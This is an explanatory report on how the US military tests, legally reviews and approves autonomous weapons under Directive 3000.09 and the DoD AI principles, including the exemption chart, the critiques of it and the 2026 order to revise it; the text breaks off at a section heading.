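# How militaries test autonomous weapons against legal and ethical requirements

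## The three checks and the standards they apply

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before a military fields a new one, up to three checks apply. Engineers and soldiers test it, and lawyers review whether anyone could use it lawfully. In the United States, a few top Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

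The United States has published most of the available rules, and the central one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House ordered a new version within 90 days. That deadline passed in September at the latest, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), a commentary from late September, still describes the 2023 directive's approval process as being in operation.

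### A munition that hunts armoured vehicles

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an army wants one that hunts armoured vehicles. A soldier draws a five-kilometre square on a map, sets a limit of thirty minutes and launches the munition. It flies to the square and films the ground. An image recogniser, a program trained on thousands of labelled photographs, scores each object in view for how closely it resembles an armoured vehicle. When a score passes a set threshold, the munition dives at that object, without anyone having picked it. If the thirty minutes run out first, the munition disarms itself and ditches.

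This munition is invented, but similar ones exist. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The munition in this example is an autonomous weapon, even though the soldier arguably selected the target, "armoured vehicles in this box". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The glossary of the Department of Defense directive excludes general classes of target, and even a single model of tank, from such groups. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" is probably too broad a group to qualify, but says the Pentagon is unclear about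 how narrow a group must be. Just Security also raises a harder case, which remains open: a brigade launches drones at one formation of tanks that scouts spotted from the air twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered.

A change of settings can also move the munition from one category to the other. The same airframe with the same recogniser becomes semi-autonomous if it must send an image back and wait for the soldier's approval. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way in the field, although it could carry out the whole mission alone.

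### What each check asks

Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a system under set conditions and judging from the results whether it meets its requirements. Developmental testing takes place during design to find faults and show that the weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to show that it works for its mission. Alongside both kinds of testing, verification checks that the builders followed the specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the intended use.

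Under the Department of Defense directive, the service that develops the munition must test it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees standards for operational testing and approves the test plans of major programmes. Testers would want to know how often the munition finds a tank parked under trees, how often it mistakenly dives at a tractor, and whether it stays inside its assigned area when an enemy jams its navigation. The directive calls for realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries", people who will put out decoys and hang up nets. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits of time and place must break off or ask the operator for more input.

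A legal weapons review is a state's formal assessment of whether its forces could use a new weapon lawfully. In the United States, the military departments must ensure that the review takes place, and the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates it for weapons that also need senior approval. Besides the test results, the lawyers need to know over what terrain and for how long the army plans to use the munition, and what checks it will make before launch. Terrain matters because a weapon that is lawful over open desert may be much harder to defend legally over a town.

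The senior review is a matter of policy, created by Directive 3000.09. It takes place before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The munition would need their approval because it attacks on its own and fits none of the directive's exemptions. They verify, among other things, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this phrase refers to broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require someone to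 steer the weapon by hand.

Wood and Hamilton point out that these checks all draw on the same evidence. If trials show the munition diving at a farm tractor on one pass in fifty, the testers record a shortfall against a requirement, the lawyers have to ask whether a soldier could lawfully launch it over farmland, and the senior officials have a figure for the risk to non-targets. Sharing evidence saves work, but it also makes the checks less independent. If the test range had no tractors on it, all three checks would miss the problem.

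### The law-of-war rules

The main standards the lawyers apply appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding, though it differs on some of their exact content.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A recognition system trained on hull shapes may give similar scores to an enemy tank, which is a lawful target, and an armoured ambulance on medical duty, which is not.

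Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The judgment rests on what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not determine whether an attack was proportionate.

Precautions in attack are the steps planners and commanders must take to protect civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

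These duties fall on people, and the Department of Defense directive assigns them to those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. The reviewing lawyer must therefore decide whether a soldier using this munition, with its limits on area and time, can meet them, and need not decide whether the munition can "understand" proportionality. The recogniser scores vehicles, but it does not measure how much destroying a tank would help the campaign, and it does not count bystanders unless it was built to. The soldier must therefore weigh military gain against civilian harm before launch, for every vehicle the munition might find during the next half hour. That may be manageable over an empty plain but probably is not over a market town. A longer time limit makes it harder, because what the soldier knew at launch becomes out of date. If a bus pulls up beside the tank after launch, a precaution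 is feasible only if the munition can detect the bus or the soldier can still communicate with the munition.

### Five principles, adopted as policy

The Pentagon holds its AI to a further set of standards. The DoD AI Ethical Principles, as the Department of Defense directive restates them, are:

- Responsible: personnel "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
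- Equitable: the department will "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, of how developers built it and of how it operates, with the help of methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness undergo testing within those uses "across their entire life cycles".
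- Governable: engineers design AI to do its intended job, with the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The principles partly overlap with the law. A munition that nobody can switch off, for example, fails the governable principle and makes precautions harder to take. But the law of war binds American forces whatever the Pentagon's policy is, and no official can waive distinction. The principles rest on a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense signed in February 2020, and a later secretary could withdraw it the same way. Writing them into Directive 3000.09 in 2023 gave them a firmer place in the approval of weapons, though the directive is also policy rather than law. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that including the department's AI policies was part of the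 motivation for the revision.

This kind of policy can change quickly. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes one such change. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy kept the label "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting the principles into practice, but specified that it means using models free of usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported from the same audit that some AI weapons and projects do not closely follow the department's guidelines. Falling short of a guideline does not in itself violate the law of war, so a lawyer could still clear such a weapon.

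Congress has so far legislated mostly to keep itself informed. The Congressional Research Service lists statutes that require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and of any waivers. A Senate defence bill would go further and put some of the directive's testing protocols into law. The bill had yet to reach the floor when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on it in June 2026.

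Additional Protocol I requires the states that joined it to conduct the legal review. The United States conducts the review as a matter of policy, but the rules its reviewers apply are law, as they are in the treaty states.

### Why a sample of tests can prove less

All of these standards lean on testing, and how much a test can prove depends on where the weapon's behaviour comes from.

In a hand-coded system, programmers write the rules. For example, a radar-hunting munition might be programmed to home in on any signal between two given frequencies. A tester can read that rule, try one signal just inside each limit and one just outside, and infer with fair confidence how the munition will respond to frequencies in between, because the code treats them all the same way. Large hand-coded programs still have bugs that nobody foresaw, but testers can search the written rules for the cause.

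A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. The munition's recogniser has a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusted until its answers matched the labels, and no line of code that defines an armoured vehicle. If the developers stop training before they install it, the weights stay fixed and an identical picture should get the same score every time, which makes tests repeatable. But nobody can tell from the weights where the boundary between "tank" and "combine harvester" lies, so testers cannot choose cases that fall just on either side of it. Two photographs that look alike to a person may get different answers.

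Suppose the recogniser gets 980 of 1,000 test photographs right. This result supports an estimated error rate of about 2% on similar photographs, but it does not show which objects the weapon will get wrong. The 20 errors may be scattered across different objects, or they may be the only 20 harvesters in the set, in which case the munition could attack nearly every harvester it encounters. If every photograph was taken in summer, the 2% estimate also does not apply to January. A snowy scene would be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data.

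An adaptive system is a learned system whose behaviour changes after fielding, through retraining or through learning in use. Adaptation is useful because enemies change how their tanks look, for example by repainting them or welding cages onto them. Wood and Hamilton note that fielded models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre of war, but they also warn that small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, in ways that are hard to trace. The score of 980 correct answers therefore applies only to the old recogniser, and an update that fixes its errors in snow may bring back its errors with harvesters. Testers can check a retrained model before it is fielded, although this can take longer than building the next version. If a munition learns in flight, nobody can test the changes before they take effect.

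The Department of Defense directive requires new testing when a weapon is changed after initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features still work. But it also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, even if the army plans to keep the munition unchanged.

### How the rules accumulated

The oldest of these rules long predate trained recognisers, and the later ones came in layers on top:

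- 1974: The United States begins legal reviews of new weapons as a matter of policy.
- 1977: States adopt Additional Protocol I. Article 36 requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. States and scholars still dispute how much the article covers.
- November 2012: The Pentagon issues the first Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists reported its aim at the time: to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including excessive collateral damage.
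- February 2020: The Secretary of Defense adopts the five AI principles.
- January 2023: The Pentagon revises the directive, adding the principles and a working group to support the senior review. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".
- December 2024: The Pentagon issues Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.
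- June 2026: The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the directive rewritten within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and does not mention the five principles.

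## Deciding whether an autonomous weapon needs senior approval

The munition that hunts armoured vehicles needs senior approval, but most weapons with some autonomy do not. The 2023 Department of Defense directive, still the latest published version, includes a one-page flow chart with four yes-or-no questions for deciding which weapons need it. A programme goes through ordinary acquisition channels if any answer is yes, and senior Pentagon officials must also review the weapon if all four are no. Testing and legal review are required either way.

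### What counts as autonomous

The chart matters only for weapons within the directive's scope. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. It also excludes mines, even though a mine, once laid, needs no operator to fire. The directive applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, points out in its review of the 2023 text that the CIA, which has actively used armed drones, is not bound by it.

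Within that scope, classification depends on who selects the target. If an operator picks the target or the specific group of targets, the weapon does not count as autonomous, even if software finds possible targets, times the shot and guides the missile. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they pick their own targets but are designed to let a person stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

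The directive's two main definitions overlap slightly. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that could pick its own targets, but whose owners never plan to let it, fits both. Under the directive, the intended use of such a weapon determines whether it needs senior review.

### The four exemptions

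Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. They may select and engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
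- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming a drone's electronics.

The chart's first question covers the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. It also covers weapons that need no new approval because they do not differ substantially from what senior officials already approved. Each of the other exemptions has its own question.

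Senior officials must review any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, because no exemption covers it. Human Rights Watch stresses that the officials may then approve such a weapon.

The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether an exemption applies, because it must submit any system that needs approval. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon will advise a service that asks. Acquisition rules must require programmes to document any exemption they rely on. The directive recommends doing this before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not require anyone to publish the reasoning.

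### Four weapons on the chart

An officer on a warship might pick out an enemy frigate and fire an anti-ship missile that flies most of the way to a stored position, then switches on its own seeker and homes in. This missile is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior approval. The directive expressly includes such "fire and forget" missiles in the semi-autonomous category, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on crew procedures, which will work better in open ocean than in a busy strait. If the missile instead hits a cargo ship that has strayed into the seeker's view, the engagement is unintended, but the missile does not become an autonomous weapon.

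Suppose a crew switches on a gun turret that guards a base. It then tracks incoming drones and shoots them down without waiting for an order each time, while an operator watches with a stop button. The turret is autonomous, but it falls under the exemption for defending staffed bases. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 directive, cited similar weapons, the ship- and ground-based Phalanx defence systems, as examples of autonomy that the military has used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

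The turret keeps its exemption only while it meets every condition. If the army also programmes it to fire at people who climb the fence, it needs senior approval. A turret at a remote radar site where nobody works probably needs approval too, because the exemption is for installations "with personnel". The operator must also be able to supervise the turret in practice, and if thirty drones arrive at once, they may have only a second or two to stop a wrong shot. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the operator to intervene.

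In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The senior review does not add to this delay for a turret that meets the conditions.

For the loitering munition, by contrast, the answer to all four questions is no, even if the army narrows its target list from armoured vehicles in general to one model of tank. The munition is still an autonomous weapon, even if the commander knows that only the enemy uses that model and the recogniser is very good at spotting it, because a model of tank is not a specific target group, though a particular formation of tanks would be. The munition is also not defending anything, and it carries explosives.

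An abort button for the soldier would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need approval because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. If the munition instead waited for the soldier to choose each tank, it would not need senior review, provided that the army intends to use it only that way. A munition that can switch between the two modes has to go through the review, even if most units would keep it in the mode where the soldier chooses each tank.

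The last case is a program that reads drone footage and satellite images and gives an intelligence officer a ranked list of likely targets. The officer picks some, and a pilot strikes them. The program does not need senior review whether or not it is part of a weapon system, but the directive's testing rules apply only if it is. In that case, the weapon system is exempt from review because it is semi-autonomous, since the definition allows software to cue potential targets to operators. If the program is a separate tool, the directive does not cover it, though other Pentagon policies on AI may.

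Software that helps identify targets can matter as much as anything on the munition. NOTUS reported that AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, helped American forces identify likely targets in the 2026 war with Iran. That use came under scrutiny after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that a model chose the school, but the strike shows how an error in targeting data can determine who is hit, however well the weapon itself performs.

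### What the officials must verify

If the answer to all four questions is no, the weapon needs both rounds of approval. In each round, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a third official must all approve, so any one of them can stop the programme.

For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to full engineering. For smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology phase. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, however it was bought, so it includes sending a prototype to a war zone but not tests, exercises or experiments. A service can therefore build an autonomous prototype and fly it on a range before any of these officials reviews it.

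| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training let them do so, and let them follow the law of war |
| Limits of time and place | The design makes the weapon finish within them, break off or ask the operator | No separate item |
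| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The safeguards are in place, and a monitoring system can pick up changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could do | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers have shown they can reprogramme it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
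| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The early review mostly covers designs and plans, and the later one mostly evidence. For the loitering munition, the officials would first look at how the designers propose to keep it inside its five-kilometre square, and two years later they would want trial results.

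Two of the early criteria, the limits on time and place and the risk to non-targets, do not reappear on the fielding list. The directive's general policy still requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon keeps to its limits, so officials should see evidence of that. Risk to non-targets is addressed less directly, through tests whose rigour must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. It is odd that the fielding list has no separate criterion for civilians, given how much of the public worry is about them.

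The directive also sets no numerical standard, such as a maximum rate of wrong engagements. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, leaving any figure to be decided elsewhere. But according to the glossary, minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

### The waiver for urgent need

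Any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last.

The waiver lifts the two rounds of approval and the list of things to verify, but it leaves in place the services' duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, which appear in other parts of the directive. If a commander needed the loitering munition next month, the rules would still require someone to test it first. However, three officials outside the programme would no longer check that the testing was good enough, and that check is probably most useful when a programme is rushed.

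The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. A weapon could therefore be in combat for a month before the committees hear about it. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive.

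### Arguments about the definitions

Just Security recommends that the Pentagon tighten its definitions rather than replace them. It raises concerns about how narrow a target group must be and about weapons that could operate autonomously but that forces field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An outsider can rarely classify such weapons from their hardware. A 2021 United Nations report described possible autonomous use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. The manufacturer disputes this and states that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Whether the drone acted autonomously depends on how soldiers used it in Libya.

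The directive forbids American commanders from using a weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval, so a unit may not switch a semi-autonomous drone to autonomous attack on its own. This rule governs how units use the drone, but the drone may have reached them without any senior official considering what would happen if someone broke the rule.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, addresses a different gap. It argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies, while the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns drones to targets makes more and more of the targeting decision. The paper cites Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a shared battlefield system called Delta connects them. It proposes defining an autonomous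 weapon system as any "agent", whether inside a munition or running as the software that commands one, that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

CSIS's proposed definition would clearly cover command software that sends drones to targets with nobody choosing them. The existing definition arguably covers it already, if the software and the drones count as one weapon system, but saying so explicitly would help. The proposal does less to bring in software that only nominates targets, because a person still selects them. CSIS nevertheless expects its definition to cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That test is much wider than the definition itself and could include the software that produces the intelligence officer's ranked list. Whoever revises the directive would have to choose between the two, because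 the wider test could leave three very busy officials with a great deal of intelligence software to review.

CSIS is also partly making a forecast, because it expects command software to select and engage targets "soon" without a human operator and does not identify an American system that does so today. The same paper urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now and to catch up with Russia, and it does not intend the wider definition to slow that work.

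### Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon's replies

Human Rights Watch has a more fundamental objection to the directive. It wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither. When the new text came out in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

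Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, gives the most sympathetic account of why the Pentagon rewrote the directive. The 2012 version had caused confusion. Human Rights Watch wrongly described it as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to building such weapons at all. Kahn reads the 2023 text as mainly clarifying when a weapon needs extra scrutiny, with a flow chart and working group meant to make the process clearer. The department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributes the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment.

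Human Rights Watch makes several complaints about wording, some stronger than others. The group noticed that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout, which could suggest a weaker obligation. A Pentagon official replied that the department's style guide requires the change, and the guide does prohibit "shall".

Human Rights Watch makes a more serious complaint about the definition of unintended engagements. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The group fears that the new wording leaves out a strike that hits its intended target but also wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby. The official answered that the department meant to broaden the definition. The full text supports the department at least in part, because the definition also includes unacceptable collateral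 damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, though what counts as unacceptable is still open to argument.

The group also objects that the drafters removed the word "control" in several places, including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. This change also looks small in practice, since the 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The official said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that dropping it was cleaner. But the word matters in diplomacy, because many states want a treaty requiring meaningful human control and the United States has repeatedly objected to that term in treaty talks.

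Human Rights Watch has a stronger case against the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate" or assign anyone to define it. The US government defends this as deliberate, arguing in a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, battlefield and task. That is reasonable, since a turret shooting down drones over a desert base needs different rules from a munition hunting tanks near a village. But the flexibility makes it hard for anyone outside the review to say that a weapon has fallen short.

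The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In this field, "in the loop" normally means that a person selects or approves each target. The directive does not require that, and weapons that work without it can be approved through the directive's senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human in the loop. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch, but readers would have thought the policy guaranteed human approval of each target.

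### Which weapons have gone through review

In March 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Perhaps no service had proposed a weapon that needed it. Programmes may also have designed weapons to qualify for the exemptions, or avoided autonomy because, as Kahn describes, some leaders saw the review as a barricade.

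Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has disclosed even less. In August 2023 a senior official said that the process had started and that its rigour was "being put into practice", but that the details were classified. DefenseScoop asked several times that year whether any weapon had been through the process. In September a spokesperson replied that the department "cannot comment" on any particular system's review, and defended the directive as a way to ensure that the military can field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. Asked again, the department did not explicitly say why it would not comment. By June 2026 it was still "largely unforthcoming", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

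The Pentagon has reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew which autonomous weapons were coming and how they chose targets could start preparing decoys. But it could publish the number of reviews, approvals and refusals without naming a weapon, as its 2019 answer in effect did. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever turned a weapon down, or how they interpret "specific target group" in a close case.

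Each year until the end of 2029, the Secretary of Defense must by law send Congress's defence committees a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defence act extended the reporting requirement to legal reviews.

### The rewriting ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House memorandum ordering a new directive, so the 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. No new text appears to be public, so a clause-by-clause comparison with the 2023 version is not yet possible. The Pentagon may have finished the new directive without releasing it. If so, the defence committees should have it or get it soon, because a 2023 law gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to notify them of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

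The memorandum gives only loose guidance on what should change. It calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, which would fit the existing testing rules, and it does not mention the four exemptions or the senior review. But it also tells agencies to accelerate AI adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who already sees the review as a barrier could cite that line to argue for wider exemptions.

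The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", but it holds commanders accountable and requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A version of the word that the 2023 drafters removed may therefore return, though with a weaker meaning than Human Rights Watch intends. A munition might meet the memorandum's definition if its operators could see afterwards that it had hit a tractor and then correct the software.

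The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order will give forces the most advanced and reliable AI "while ensuring their responsible use". Earlier in the year, however, the Pentagon had moved to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interpreted that move as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

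Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, argued against haste in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that if a hastily fielded weapon harmed an ally's troops or civilians, that ally might restrict American access to its bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to trick the weapon into causing such harm. He asked for answers by 26 June and had not received a reply when NOTUS reported on the letter that month.

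Horowitz, the former official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the drafters had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology, and that the military has its own reasons to insist on reliable weapons. Those reasons may well protect the testing rules, since commanders want munitions that hit their targets. They are less likely to protect the review of risks to non-targets, because a munition that reliably destroys tanks can still sometimes hit a tractor.

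## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be tested

Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that its use will be consistent with the Pentagon's five AI principles, but Directive 3000.09 does not explain how. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes operational testers responsible for part of this. They must judge whether a weapon is effective (it accomplishes its mission) and suitable (troops can operate and maintain it in the field), and an evaluation of the five principles must inform both findings. A programme's test strategy must also "document and demonstrate alignment" with the principles "in the context of the operational mission".

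So a munition that destroys tanks but ignores its operator's stop button could get a poor report for that reason. This is not guaranteed, because "inform" is a weak verb and the manual does not make any principle a pass-or-fail item. A programme first has to decide what a weapon must do on a test range to count as "governable" or "equitable".

### What the manual and the toolkit supply

Both clauses refer readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit "for specifics". The toolkit is an online collection of assessments, tools and document templates that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released in 2023. Its main assessment, called SHIELD, covers a project from setting its goals to monitoring the finished system. The project team uses it to record concerns and track what it does about them. The team building the loitering munition might record that the recogniser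 could mistake combine harvesters for tanks, and name an engineer to deal with the problem. It might also choose a way to measure the improvement, but the toolkit would not specify how many such mistakes are acceptable.

The Department of Defense manual also lists things to evaluate alongside the principles, many of which are easier to test. Testers must look at how often the system performs unintended tasks, how well users can predict its actions, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. They must also support safeguards for the fielded weapon, such as automatic alerts and the ability to go back to an earlier version of the software. A programme could therefore meet much of the ethics requirement with data it has to collect anyway, which saves effort but also makes it easy to relabel an ordinary test report as an ethics evaluation.

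The programme still has to choose the measures, the conditions and the pass marks. Under the manual, the chief AI officer is responsible for guidance on "definitions of requirements and testability" that would let programmes show that they follow the principles. Where such guidance is missing or vague, each programme sets its own definition of ethical performance and tests against that.

Some projects have no requirements based on ethical principles, so testers have no such requirements to test against. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten Pentagon components about one AI project each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four of them answered that no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. The tenets are six priorities that the Pentagon set in 2021 for putting its ethical principles for AI into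 practice, and one of them is about requirements. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common this is across the department, and not all ten projects were weapons.

### What a test can show about each principle

Reliability is the principle that testers know best. The manual calls for measures such as precision and recall. For the loitering munition, precision is the share of the objects it labels as armoured vehicles that are armoured vehicles, and recall is the share of real armoured vehicles that it recognises. Testers can also cut off a sensor in flight and time the recovery, since reliable AI should withstand errors, according to the manual's glossary. The principle also calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", which are set out only in documents. If the document limits the munition to open farmland in summer, testers can check how it performs there, and a commander planning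 to use it in winter can see that its reliability in snow has not been established.

"Equitable" is much harder to apply to a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and a programme can show it took those steps by documenting them. The manual's glossary instead describes a result: AI capabilities "that are fair and operate in an unbiased manner". Testers can measure differences in error rates between regions, types of vehicle or, for a weapon that targets people, groups of people. To measure fairness, they also need a definition of it, and reasonable definitions conflict.

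Suppose the munition recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks, in both the north and the south of a country. The north has 100 tanks and 1,000 tractors, so the munition would pick out 90 tanks and 10 tractors as targets. The south has 10 tanks and 1,000 tractors, so it would pick out 9 tanks and 10 tractors there. The error rates are the same in both regions, but tractors make up 10% of the targets in the north and more than half in the south. Engineers could reduce the southern share by setting a stricter threshold there, but the munition would then miss more of the south's tanks. The manual does not specify whether fairness means equal error rates or equal shares of tractors among the targets. An officer or official has to choose, preferably before the tests, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick whichever definition the weapon meets.

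Traceability depends mostly on documents. The manual requires data cards, which describe where a dataset came from and how its makers labelled it, and model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performed. Testers can check that these exist and that outsiders can audit them. They could also give investigators the logs of twenty test flights, some of which ended in a wrong dive, and count how often the investigators work out what the munition detected and when. A loitering munition usually destroys its log when it explodes, so investigators will have little evidence from the flights that most need investigating unless the munition transmits its data before impact.

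"Responsible" is the principle least suited to testing. The directive applies it only to personnel, but the manual's glossary extends it to the AI itself, which is also supposed to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care in a responsible manner". This definition is circular, and it credits software with judgment and care. No test of a munition can show that it takes responsibility. Testers can check whether the controls give a soldier enough information and time to decide. But testing the weapon can't show whether the army trains that soldier properly, names the officer who authorises each launch and investigates mistakes, and the army may do these things well in one brigade and badly in the next.

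### Writing a requirement for "governable"

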